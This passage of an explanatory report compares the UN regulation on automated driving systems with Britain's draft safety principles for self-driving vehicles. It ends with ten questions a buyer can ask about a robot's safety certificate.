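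- *An audited safety management system.* This covers how the company manages safety over the vehicle's whole life. UN News (2026) confirms that the audit is a requirement.
- *Tests.* GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing. The manufacturer also has to show that its test methods are credible, which includes its simulator.
- *Reports from the road.* Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain among the reportable events.

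The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and its software must not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The regulators have therefore largely agreed with supporters of structured argument. However, they require more outside scrutiny than UL 4600, which allows the independent assessor to be a colleague of the developer.

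Of the accounts of the four private assessments, only Oxbotica's mentions a safety case. None mentions an audited safety management system or a duty to report accidents once the vehicle is in use. Omitting the reporting duty is the most serious gap, because regulators rely on reports from operation to find out that an approval was a mistake.

An audit of the management system comes closer to judging a safety-case method than any product certificate does. The auditor can ask how the company finds hazards, who decides that an update is minor, and what happened to the last ten field reports. The regulator still needs the safety case and the tests to judge the vehicle.

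Approval depends heavily on who reviews the safety case. Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could take its safety case to the authority it expects to be most lenient. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found mostly different faults in the same argument, and two national authorities might do the same. The draft *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies agree more closely on what counts as evidence. Officials and industry held their first workshop on applying the rules only in October 2026 (minutes listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA sensibly warns against treating the rules as "the definitive validation of this technology".

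### Britain's draft safety principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain plans to require national authorisation, in addition to type approval, before a vehicle can drive itself on British roads. A regulator would then monitor the vehicle in use. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft Statement of Safety Principles to guide the authorisation. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation on it closed on 9 September.

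The proposed standard is again the careful and competent human driver. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported this standard and 39 per cent opposed it. The department decided to describe it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, because an examiner can test behaviour before the vehicle is authorised. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, in which the vehicle must drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner.

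The department argues that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This inference is reasonable for people, because an examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume that the person would also recognise a child crouching beside a parked car. The examiner would need to check that assumption for a trained detector. The department's own evidence that automated vehicles can improve safety consists of outcomes, including research by Waymo that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. The department acknowledges that other operators' results may differ.

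The Act partly makes up for this weakness. The government must assess the national self-driving fleet every year, including how far its performance matches the principles. A vehicle that satisfied its examiners but later hurt people could therefore lose its authorisation, if the records are good enough to show what happened.

Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government saw no need for separate principles on explainability or cyber resilience. Other parts of the framework may cover them, but an assessor who can't find out why a vehicle braked will have trouble judging whether it would brake next time. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without them, assessors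 could interpret "careful and competent" differently.

### Questions to ask about a certificate

None of these road rules covers the warehouse cart, but its buyer can ask for much of the same information. The assessment report will contain more of it than the certificate, so the buyer should ask for the report too.

1. *What did the assessor examine?* The answer should give the model, the hardware and the software version. If the certificate covers version 5.1 and the cart runs 5.3, the buyer needs the assessment of the changes.
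2. *Which requirements did the assessor use, and who wrote them?* If they belong to the assessor, the buyer should read them before giving the certificate any weight.
3. *Did anyone test a real machine?* A review of the concept is useful, but it can't show that the detector works.
4. *Where does the certificate apply?* A cart approved for level floors may not stop in time on a ramp, and a tractor approved for gated yards has no approval for the road outside.
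5. *What did the assessor find wrong?* A report with corrected faults and remaining conditions is more reassuring than one with no findings.
6. *Who advised the developer, who paid, and who made the decision?* The developer normally pays, which is hard to avoid. The person who decides should not have helped with the design.
7. *Does the assessor's accreditation cover this work?* Accreditation applies to a defined scope, and a laboratory with accreditation for electrical tests may have none for trained detectors.
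8. *Which results did the assessor accept from somebody else?* This matters most if they came from a supplier whose parts are in the robot.
9. *What happens after an update or an accident?* The buyer should know who has to be told, how quickly, and who can suspend the certificate.
10. *Did the assessor test the claims about the method?* If the maker advertises a scalable safety process, the buyer can ask how many hours each new site took and how many planted errors the shorter reviews caught.
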